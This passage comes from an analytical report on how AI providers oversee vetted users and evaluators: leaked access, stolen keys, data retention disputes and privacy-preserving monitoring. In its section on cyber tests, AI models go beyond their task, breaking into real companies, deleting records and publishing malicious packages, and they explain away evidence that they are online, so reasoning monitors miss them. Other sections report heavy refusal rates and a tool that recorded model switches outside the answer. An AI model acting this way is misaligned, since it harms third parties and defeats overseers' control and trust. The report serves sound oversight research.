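Real misuse would probably be too rare to compare the regimes. If 1 organisation in 100 misused its access, 300 organisations would produce about three cases. The researchers could stage misuse instead, with the consent of each organisation's management. A tester would use an ordinary employee's login to make requests outside the agreed purpose, aimed at imitation targets. With 100 staged cases in each group, the researchers could measure the share each regime caught to within about 10 percentage points. They would also record how long detection took, how many harmful answers the tester received before then, and how many honest users the provider suspended.

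Staged cases would show how well each regime catches misuse, but not how much it deters. To measure deterrence, an independent body could keep a sealed copy of every group's requests and login records, then compare samples at the end of the year. The copies would serve the same purpose as Olken's road samples. Serious misuse might be too rare to measure this way, but smaller breaches, such as shared logins, might be common enough. If users knew about the copies, they might behave more carefully in every group, which would make the regimes look more alike than they are.

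Someone other than the provider should decide whether to publish the results. If the provider could withhold studies in which its monitoring did badly, the published studies would be as selective as the cases it publishes.

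## Whether vetted users still need watching

The organisations in such an experiment would all have passed vetting, and a vetted institution can argue that it has earned some privacy. It has told the provider who its staff are and what they want the model for, and it could lose its access and reputation if it lied. If it evaluates models, it also needs some independence from the company it is judging.

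Charnock and colleagues give this side some support. They think evaluators are unlikely to leak a developer's secrets, and that developers can probably manage the risk with methods other industries use for auditors. These include confidentiality agreements, background checks on staff, accounts that expire automatically, and limits on what each person can see. None of these requires anyone to read the evaluator's work. But Charnock and colleagues also recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did.

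The other side replies that vetting shows what an institution intended when it applied, but is a poor guide to whether access will leak to outsiders, someone will steal a login, an employee will set something up carelessly, or an AI agent will go beyond its task. All four have happened to people and companies that were trusted for good reason.

### Access that leaks

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to LLaMA, then one of the more advanced language models. The model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) treat the case as accidental exposure caused by human and technical errors and weak protections. But somebody had to upload the files, and may well have done it on purpose.

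Vetting has to be almost perfect when a single leak can make a model's weights public. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 1,000 researchers, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 63%. Monitoring wouldn't have helped either when the weights of Meta's model leaked, because the researchers had their own copies.

Even a hosted model can reach people its developer hasn't approved. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, but Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a small group from a private online forum had been using it since the day it was announced. According to Fortune (2026), one member was an outside contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

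The evidence for this is fairly good. The Next Web notes that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The incident may be the same as the misuse by data-labelling contractors described earlier, which also involved Mythos Preview. However, the two accounts describe different ways of gaining access.

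SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats Bloomberg's report that the group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. The source is an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who may have wanted to make the group look harmless. If the report is true, a classifier that looks for hacking would have found nothing wrong, because the requests were innocent even though the people sending them had no right to use the model. To notice the unauthorized use, Anthropic would have had to compare the logins with a list of approved people, which doesn't involve reading any requests, or see that a contractor's access was being used for something other than the contractor's job.

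### Stolen credentials

Some businesses that keep their customer records with the software company Salesforce had connected those records to Drift, an AI chatbot made by Salesloft. Drift held tokens, which let one program use another without entering a password each time. In August 2025 Google's security researchers reported that thieves had stolen these tokens and used them to copy large amounts of the businesses' data. Hurel and colleagues recount that the thieves were mainly looking for more credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud services.

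The businesses had good reason to trust Drift, and Salesforce's systems worked as intended when they accepted its tokens. Checking Salesloft's intentions, however carefully, would not have kept the thieves out. A business monitoring Drift's activity might have noticed that the chatbot was suddenly copying far more records than it needed to answer customers' questions.

Something similar happened to the testing organisation METR. METR (2026) reports that in March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A fault in the software, which an AI model had largely written, turned off the login check without warning, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach the server. A thief took an API key from it and, over about three weeks, used roughly $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free.

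METR failed to notice partly because it is an unusual customer. Its evaluations use enormous amounts of computation and often produce strange errors, so its staff were used to both. It also lacked the warnings that would have alerted an ordinary business. As a trusted partner, it had free, unlimited credits, so nobody received a bill, and that kind of key could not have a spending limit.

The damage was limited to the credits because the researcher's key worked only for public models. METR has stricter protections for keys to unreleased models and to models without safeguards. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, a standard auditor's report on how well an organisation has designed its security controls as of a particular date. The certificate is useful evidence, but it can't cover a server that an employee later sets up on a personal account.

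In May METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. At about the same time, an outside researcher found a fault in METR's public website that could have exposed unpublished test results, including sensitive models' results that METR had put in the database by mistake. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the fault. The fault shows how easily an organisation can expose stored test records, which is a reason to give evaluators more privacy.

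### Tests that attacked real companies

In 2026, some tests of hacking ability involved both carelessness and agents that exceeded their task. In a "capture-the-flag" test, an evaluator tells a model to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. The model runs without the classifiers that normally block hacking, so the simulation must keep it from reaching real computers.

Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers, had left some of its test systems connected to the internet. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during one of these tests, and nobody noticed. From April, three more Claude models did the same. Their instructions said they had no internet access.

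- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

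On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and had found three of the four incidents by the second. On 27 July it informed Irregular and the two affected companies it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything.

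Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website. In early August Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, but that is not evidence that a Google model attacked anyone.

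Anthropic found the January incident in August, while collecting records for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated check picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The companies explain the failure differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test, in which staff had made up a company name without noticing that it matched a real web address. Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the name can't explain them all. Irregular also says it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached. A professor quoted by The Record thought this was probably true but could mislead, because Irregular's customers are the AI developers,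 not the companies their models attacked.

Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on poor set-up, but by September it had decided that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its attack and made it clearer that the targets were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated copy of the test, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Even an honest evaluator may therefore be unable to promise that the model it is testing will stay within the rules.

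### What monitoring would have changed

AISI, the British testing institute, had a similar problem that July but found it much sooner. OpenAI (2026) describes a test that began on 25 July, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 actions outside the limits of the test, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI told OpenAI about them on 3 August.

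| Incident | Time before anyone noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | At least six months | Anthropic was collecting records for METR |
| Earliest of the three later Claude incidents | About three months | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Theft of METR's key | About three weeks | METR realised that the extra use wasn't an evaluation |
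| Actions outside AISI's test | Up to three days | Live monitoring of data transfers |

The comparison is a little unfair to Irregular and Anthropic. AISI knew its models were online and had an obvious reason to monitor their traffic, while the other two thought theirs were offline. But that mistaken belief is also the best argument for monitoring, because people rarely look for a fault they are sure they don't have.

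Anthropic had the records of its own incidents, but it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first search contained a break-in. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one break-in, and would have needed to read roughly 45,000 to have a 90% chance. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had given no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Still, Anthropic could not have found the January break-in in August if it had not kept the records.

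Live monitoring would have had time to work, since each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. But it is hard to do. Irregular points out that ordinary security software flags nearly everything in a hacking test as an attack, and that break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Monitoring therefore has to take into account which targets the test allows.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the incidents. The ordinary classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, but presumably also much of the authorised hacking, leaving little to evaluate. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because they too accepted its repeated claims that it was in a simulation. These results are encouraging for live monitoring, but Anthropic already knew what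 to look for, and the next incident may look different.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for what Reuters reports as "several weeks", and had resumed them by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these rules:

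- Keep the test off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Look for weaknesses in the test environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Make sure the model can actually complete the task, because a model that can't is more likely to look elsewhere.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and word the limits as instructions instead of as facts about the test.
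- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end the test if it goes outside the limits.

Anthropic had already trusted these organisations with its unreleased models. It continued to trust them, but stopped assuming that trusted people would always notice when something went wrong.

### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues' report came out in May 2026, two months before these incidents became public. They wrote it for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, drawing on workshops and discussions with 39 experts. Google supported the project financially. The report covers outside companies and independent researchers who evaluate closed models, but not government regulators.

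The report sorts the dangers into seven categories. Three concern the model itself: someone may steal a working copy, learn enough about how the developer built it to make something similar, or alter it. The others are jailbreaks, accidental exposure of sensitive information, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. The report treats real-world harm, which it calls "weaponisation", as a possible result of these.

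Its Access–Risk Matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. The summary lists six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, but the matrix has eight rows because it divides some kinds further. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means that the access makes an attack noticeably easier, and "low" means that it helps only indirectly.

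The table below shows the row for an evaluator who can send queries and read the answers, and adds some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend for each danger. Altering the model has no rating because this evaluator can't do that.

| Danger | Rating | Some recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model, by training a copy on its answers | Medium | Log and review sessions; screen staff |
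| Working out how to build a similar model | Low | Review patterns of queries |
| Jailbreaks | High | Limit the testing period; agree how to report weaknesses |
| Real-world harm | Medium | Vet the evaluator; require quick reports of dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Train staff; require notice of incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Use hardware keys; monitor for unusual use |
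| Access that lasts too long | Medium | Make credentials expire; check who still has access |

Vetting the evaluator and screening its staff deal with only part of this list. Someone also has to review sessions and look for unusual use while the evaluator is working, and check from time to time who still has access. That amounts to continuous monitoring with periodic audits, even though the taskforce considers queries one of the two least risky kinds of access overall. Whoever stole METR's key gained query access, and METR had no monitoring for unusual use.

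The report also makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls, such as making credentials expire. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for all the contractual controls and nearly all the procedures, and the evaluator is solely responsible for none. This seems to give evaluators too little responsibility. METR was in the best position to stop a researcher from putting a key on a personal server, and Irregular was in the best position to check its own network. Sharing a duty can also mean that neither side does it. Anthropic blames its first three incidents on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular about internet access. An agreement naming one company to check the connection might have prevented this.

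Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect to revise them. The ratings don't estimate how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do, so a provider can't add them up to decide which evaluator to watch most closely. The report mentions models that misbehave on their own but focuses mostly on people. For test environments, the matrix rates only jailbreaks and access that lasts too long. A provider that followed the matrix carefully in June could still have overlooked the possibility that a model would leave its test environment and attack someone else.

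### Motives and security

Trusting a user involves confidence both in their motives (that they want to follow the rules) and in their security (that they can keep other people, and the model itself, from breaking them). METR, Irregular and Salesloft gave little reason to doubt their motives, but all three failed on security. Of the people in these cases, only the contractor in the group using Mythos Preview, and perhaps whoever uploaded LLaMA, seem to have deliberately abused a developer's trust. More thorough vetting of users' intentions would therefore have prevented few of these incidents.

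Trust in a user's motives and trust in its security justify different privileges. If a provider trusts a security firm's motives, it can let the firm use a model with reduced refusals. If it also trusts the firm's own security, it can leave more of the checking to the firm. Good motives alone are a poor reason to lift a spending limit or accept logins from anywhere, because someone who stole the firm's credentials would benefit from both.

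Providers also need different evidence to judge a user's motives and its security. References, a declared purpose and a clean record give some evidence of motives. Security is easier to test directly. With management's permission, a provider could use a copy of a firm's key from an unfamiliar address and see how long the firm takes to report it. In March 2026 METR might have taken three weeks. It has since begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys, so it would probably do better now. A provider would still have to repeat the test as a firm's staff and software changed.

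This also narrows the disagreement about privacy. A provider can look for many signs of a stolen login without reading requests. A vetted institution can reasonably ask the provider's staff not to read its work, but it has much less reason to object to checks on its keys. An agent that runs for hours with its safeguards off needs closer supervision, because someone has to know what it is doing to tell whether it has gone outside the test. The institution could do this monitoring itself, provided the monitor alerts a person who can stop the agent immediately.

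## What oversight costs users, providers and researchers

A vetted institution may accept checks on its keys but not want a provider to store its requests. In the summer of 2026, many large companies took roughly this position towards Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic changed its terms within three months.

### The 2026 retention dispute

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a note from the research firm Forrester, warned that a company's zero-retention agreement would not apply to its Fable 5 requests and that the company could not opt out. Anthropic required companies with these agreements to turn on storage in every workspace where employees would use Fable, so employees had to know which workspace they could use for which documents.

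TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported on 11 June that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable while its lawyers studied the rule. The concern was customer data and confidential information, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Reuters was relaying The Verge, so both accounts may come from a single report.

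*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, claims that many businesses declined to use the model, but gives no count. Anthropic itself said that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that stored their data. This is better evidence, because the company had little reason to exaggerate the trouble its own rule had caused.

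Large companies already monitor their own staff for misuse, so most of these customers didn't mind software checking their traffic, but they were concerned about who would hold the data and who might read it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes how eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks worked through these questions with Anthropic for months.

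Anthropic had expected to lose more business if "competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios). OpenAI did not, confirming in August that approved business customers could use its most capable models without data retention. On 1 September Anthropic announced a system that leaves the stored records with the customer, and gave eligible customers zero data retention until the system was ready. The change, which Willing (2026) calls a reversal after pushback from customers in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, was only partial. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, explains that the early version, released on 23 November, still requires 30 days of storage, though customers can now store the records themselves.

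It is unclear how many sales Anthropic lost because of the rule. Days before the November release, the company completed what Metz calls the largest initial public offering in history, so it could evidently bear the loss. But it had softened the rule by then.

### Which legal duties conflict with storage

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers only information about identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to a chip design or to most source code. Some reports exaggerate the legal problem. Willing, for example, writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. Where the law does apply, a company can't keep personal data for longer than the purpose requires, but it can use an outside supplier under a suitable contract. Storing data for thirty days to detect misuse could meet both conditions. The company would still have to justify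 the storage, tell people about it where necessary, and check any transfer to the United States. It would have more trouble justifying the storage of flagged material, which Anthropic can keep for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, also lets a supplier store a hospital's patient records if it signs a "business associate agreement", a contract that obliges it to protect them. Anthropic offers these agreements and specifies which set-ups can use its Covered Models under one. Without an agreement, a hospital would generally break the law by sending patient records to the model, even if the provider deleted them at once.

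Rules about who may see information cause a more serious conflict. A court order in a lawsuit may name the people who can read the other side's documents. A bank has to limit who knows about a planned merger, because anyone who knows could trade on it. Scanning the text with software may comply with these rules, but letting a reviewer at the provider read it may not. Law firms often keep files with outside companies, so storage alone seldom breaches their duty of confidentiality. But they must take reasonable care over who can read the files, and some clients require the firm to ask them first.

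Contracts probably cause as much trouble as legislation. Many companies have promised to tell customers which suppliers hold the customers' data. Anthropic heard that adding one more supplier could require a company to notify all those customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive data. These obligations don't make storage illegal, but they create a lot of work for a company that only wants to use one more model.

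Some laws require companies to keep records. American brokers, for example, have to preserve many business communications for at least three years, so a broker that chooses zero data retention may need to keep its own copies. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and can store requests and answers where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse.

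### Refusals, suspensions and waiting

Live classifiers also prevent users from getting some of the answers they are paying for. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent organisations that tested Fable 5 in June. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that the safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks in its general index to the weaker Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards diverted about 35%. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity.

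Test questions are harder and more scientific than most people's requests, so these rates overstate how often safeguards divert ordinary users' requests. Diverted requests also often get worse answers. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, while the pass rate on tasks that the safeguards diverted was 17.6%, though those tasks may also have been harder.

These refusals result from blocking, which a provider may do under any of the regimes. A provider that stores requests might be able to block fewer of them, because it could still notice misuse later.

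Wrongful suspensions are rarer but do more damage. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 230 a day, or 0.4% of all its bans in that period. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher, since some honest users won't appeal and others will lose their appeals. While waiting for an appeal to be read, a student can use another chatbot, but a business that has built its software on the model may have to stop work.

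Vetting makes honest users wait for access. The evidence on how long they wait is mostly anecdotal; some applicants, for example, reported approval within a business day. A long wait would do more harm than it seems, because a new model's advantage is temporary. If open models catch up in six months, a security firm that waits two months for approval loses a third of the time in which the model would give it an advantage over attackers who use open models.

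### What providers pay

Reviewers' time is probably the largest running cost of monitoring. In the earlier worked example, a classifier raised about 10,000 false alarms in 10 million requests. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. The strong second check left 186 alarms, true and false, which would take 31 hours to review. The cost therefore depends mainly on how well software filters the alarms before a person sees them. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic set a target of January 2027 for a system that investigates possible cyberattacks on some of its products with little or no human involvement.

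A provider can also pass the work to its customers. Under Anthropic's new system, the customer's own staff deal with the alerts. A large bank already has people who do this at all hours, but a small firm may have nobody to read an alert at night.

Every audit takes staff time. If two auditors spend three weeks on each customer, auditing 300 customers a year would take 9,000 working days, enough work for about 40 full-time auditors.

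Storage is cheap by comparison. If a customer sends a million requests in 30 days, at 100 kilobytes each, storing them takes 100 gigabytes and would cost about $2 a month at 2 cents a gigabyte. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that he expected the storage fees to be "immaterial" relative to what customers already pay for cloud storage. Reading and moving the data costs extra, but Turow's forecast looks reasonable. Anthropic's tests showed that live classifiers are cheap too.

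Stored records are also worth stealing. Anthropic warned investors that hackers could obtain users' personal data, perhaps by getting jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that a theft is likely. But storing records increases what a thief could take. Someone who broke into a provider for one day would get 30 days of requests if the provider kept them that long, but only that day's requests if it stored nothing. Periodic audits create a similar risk. A security firm that kept three years of logs for its auditors could have them all stolen, although only that firm and its clients would suffer.

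Courts can also demand stored records. OpenAI said that the order to preserve chat logs in the *New York Times* case didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because the company had never kept their data.

Outside evaluators take up a provider's time in other ways. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers need staff to set up safeguards and oversee the testing, and that longer evaluations may interfere with release dates. They suggest following common standards to shorten negotiations and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

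### Evaluators whose tests the developer can read

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tests AI models on abstract puzzles that are supposed to be new to them. In June 2026 it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's private questions for 30 days and could have trained its next model on them.

ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. It still expects some questions to leak over time, so it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It also compares scores on its public and private questions for signs that models have been trained on the private ones.

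An evaluator could check a particular provider more directly. She could give the provider a random 200 of her 400 questions, then ask its next model all 400. If that model does much better on the half that the provider could have stored, the provider has probably used them. With 200 questions in each half, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance. She can do this only once, because the second test exposes the remaining questions.

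Stored tests also let a developer fix only what the evaluator measured. If a model has 1,000 weaknesses and an evaluator finds 20, the developer can repair those 20 and pass the same test with 980 left. A developer that dislikes her results can also close her account or leave her out of the next round of early testing, so she may soften her conclusions without anyone asking her to.

These dangers rest more on argument than on known cases. ARC Prize's refusal shows that an evaluator took the first danger seriously, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic wanted the questions. Anthropic's promise not to train new models on the stored data protects a puzzle test fairly well, but does less for someone who tests safeguards. Forrester notes that Anthropic also rules out any use unrelated to safety, but using a tester's successful jailbreaks to improve a classifier is a safety purpose. The new customer-held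 system offers more protection because Anthropic won't use the data to train classifiers either, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

Safeguards can also make test results misleading. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passed a question from Fable to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable at 93.18% (second in the ranking) when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and at 55.56% (94th) when refusals counted as failures.

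Developers could keep the people who review an evaluator's logs separate from those who build the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend this separation to protect the developer's secrets from evaluators, and it could also protect the evaluator's test questions from the developer. The reviewers could stop an agent that was attacking a real company but would have no authority to pass the questions to the training team. Exempting evaluators from monitoring would be a poor alternative, given what happened in Irregular's tests.

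The developer and evaluator could also agree in advance how the developer may use the logs. The agreement could state who may open them and why, set a date for deleting them, and give the evaluator a record of each access. It could also require the developer to delay non-urgent fixes until the evaluator has finished. The developer could agree to give reasons before closing an evaluator's account and to let someone outside the company hear the appeal. There is little time to negotiate these terms when an evaluator has only a week with the model.

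### Who is left out

If access depends on institutional standing, people without it lose out, and nobody records the loss. Major technology firms tend to get access first. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares its Mythos models, launched with 12 of them, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Some of the new organisations work in power, water and healthcare, which partly addresses the earlier complaint that operators of critical infrastructure were missing. But even 20 countries would be only about a tenth of the world's total.

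Organisations outside the programme get some benefit from it. IAPS notes that the partners' software is so widely used that repairing it helps defenders everywhere. A hospital outside Glasswing gains when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, though nobody will look for flaws in the hospital's own old equipment. Even if access were open, many organisations could not afford Mythos, which costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

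The exclusion may also be temporary. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards. If they did, the hospital would get a comparable tool at the same time as the criminals who attack hospitals.

Large institutions also have more influence over the terms of oversight. The customers that Anthropic consulted on its new system included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. People on consumer plans had no such say. Axios reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers them zero data retention.

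### The costs under each regime

In this table, "measured" means that somebody counted or tested the cost, and "reported" means that a company, researcher or journalist has described it. "Argued" means that the cost is inferred from reasoning alone. The column for periodic audits includes the vetting that comes before them.

| Cost | Continuous monitoring | Periodic audits | Light-touch review |
|---|---|---|---|
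| Exposure of confidential work | Provider stores requests, often for 30 days (reported) | Auditor reads a sample (argued) | Little, since nobody keeps the text (argued) |
| Conflict with contracts and professional duties | Regulated firms had difficulty using Fable (reported) | Smaller, if the auditor has permission to see the material (argued) | Smallest, though some firms must keep their own records (argued) |
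| Wrongful refusals | 8% to 35% of tasks diverted in two tests of Fable (measured) | The same if live classifiers run (argued) | The same if live classifiers run (argued) |
| Wrongful suspensions | 42,000 bans overturned in six months (measured) | Fewer, if users get time to correct faults (argued) | Honest users may lack records to clear themselves (argued) |
| Delay before access | None from monitoring itself (argued) | One business day for some applicants (reported) | None (argued) |
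| Staff time | Depends on how well software filters alarms (argued) | Often several weeks for each audit (reported) | Only complaints and incidents (argued) |
| Computing and storage | Classifiers add under 1% (measured); storage fees "immaterial" (reported) | Customer keeps its own logs (argued) | Under 1% if classifiers run (measured) |
| Theft or court orders | Court made OpenAI preserve chat logs (reported) | Customer's logs are exposed, perhaps for years (argued) | Court order didn't affect zero-retention customers (reported) |
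| Lost sales | Microsoft limited its staff's use of Fable (reported) | Some firms may refuse inspections (argued) | Few (argued) |
| Evaluators' independence | ARC Prize declined to test Fable (reported) | Auditor may see part of a private test (argued) | Tests stay private, but accounts can still be closed (argued) |
| Exclusion of small or new users | Less, since monitoring can make up for weak credentials (argued) | Glasswing began with large technology firms (reported) | Least (argued) |

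## Who should hold the records and decide who is trusted

The harm that stored requests can do depends largely on who stores them, which could be the provider, the customer, an outside auditor or the state. A different party can decide which users to trust. For instance, a bank could hold its own records while the provider decides whether to close the bank's account.

The provider is the obvious candidate to hold the records and decide who is trusted, because it already handles every request. It can compare one customer's requests with another's, read the text behind an alert and close an account at once. But it also sells to the people it judges, and it may lose control of what it stores. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI had to preserve its logs and hand over 20 million user chats in the *New York Times* case.

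During 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic designed systems that leave the text with the customer while the provider's software goes on checking it.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 for customers with zero data retention. If the security firm uses it, OpenAI's older checks still score each request individually, and the text of the request and the answer stays on infrastructure that the firm controls. At the time, OpenAI was also developing a version in which the text is stored on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the firm holds.

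OpenAI's software then analyses related exchanges together for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards or an agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the software discards the text afterwards and keeps only narrowly defined signals about any abuse.

If the software finds something, the firm gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The firm investigates using its own records and can send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal. Otherwise, OpenAI's staff can't see flagged text, apart from the exception for images of child abuse.

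OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, but in late November *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, found that only a small group of companies had the system and that OpenAI had set no date for a wider launch. Press coverage that week describes the rollout without mentioning the white paper, so if OpenAI published it, it drew little notice. The early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

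### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. If the security firm used this system, its requests and Claude's answers would go to the firm's own account with a cloud company, encrypted with the firm's keys. Once the text is there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.

Automated systems then scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of a stolen key, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which the firm can collect from its storage or feed into its ordinary security software. Help Net Security reports that a Safety Case contains neither requests nor answers, so the firm's staff have to look up the exchanges in their own records. Nobody at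 Anthropic needs to review it.

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A customer that declined fully automated review would presumably still let Anthropic's approved reviewers see flagged text.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Status in late November 2026 | A small group of companies | Public beta, with Microsoft's Foundry service still to come |
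| Where the text is | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses that |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that |
| What the check reads | Related requests and answers | A rolling window of requests and answers |
| Who runs the check | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon and Google on services they manage |
| Who receives an alert | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer |
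| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider can still do | Block single requests; act on the signal | Block single requests; its powers after an alert are less clear |

The important difference is what the provider learns. OpenAI learns when its software raises an alert about the firm and how serious the alert is. Anthropic describes flags as going directly to customers, whose staff "take it from there", and its announcement includes no rule for customers that do nothing about a flag.

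### Whether the provider's staff really can't look

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises "complete privacy" under the company's system, the same as under zero data retention. This is an exaggeration, because the customer still has to keep 30 days of text that a thief could take or a court could demand. As of early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a court could obtain such records in a lawsuit against the AI company, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

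The narrower claim that software can look for misuse without employees reading the text is plausible. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that security teams have worked from derived signals for a generation. He thinks the difficulty is verifying the arrangement. He also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

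But even if a provider's employees can't read the text, its software has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever it is stored. The customer therefore has to trust that the software sends back only what the provider says it does, and that an employee can't secretly change it to send back more.

Confidential computing lets a customer check which program is running before the program can decrypt the customer's text, through a process called "remote attestation". The program runs in a sealed part of a chip, and the chip produces a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the program. The customer's computer confirms that the signature is genuine and compares the fingerprint with that of a version somebody has inspected. It releases the decryption key only if the two match. If an employee altered the program, its fingerprint would change and the customer's computer would withhold the key.

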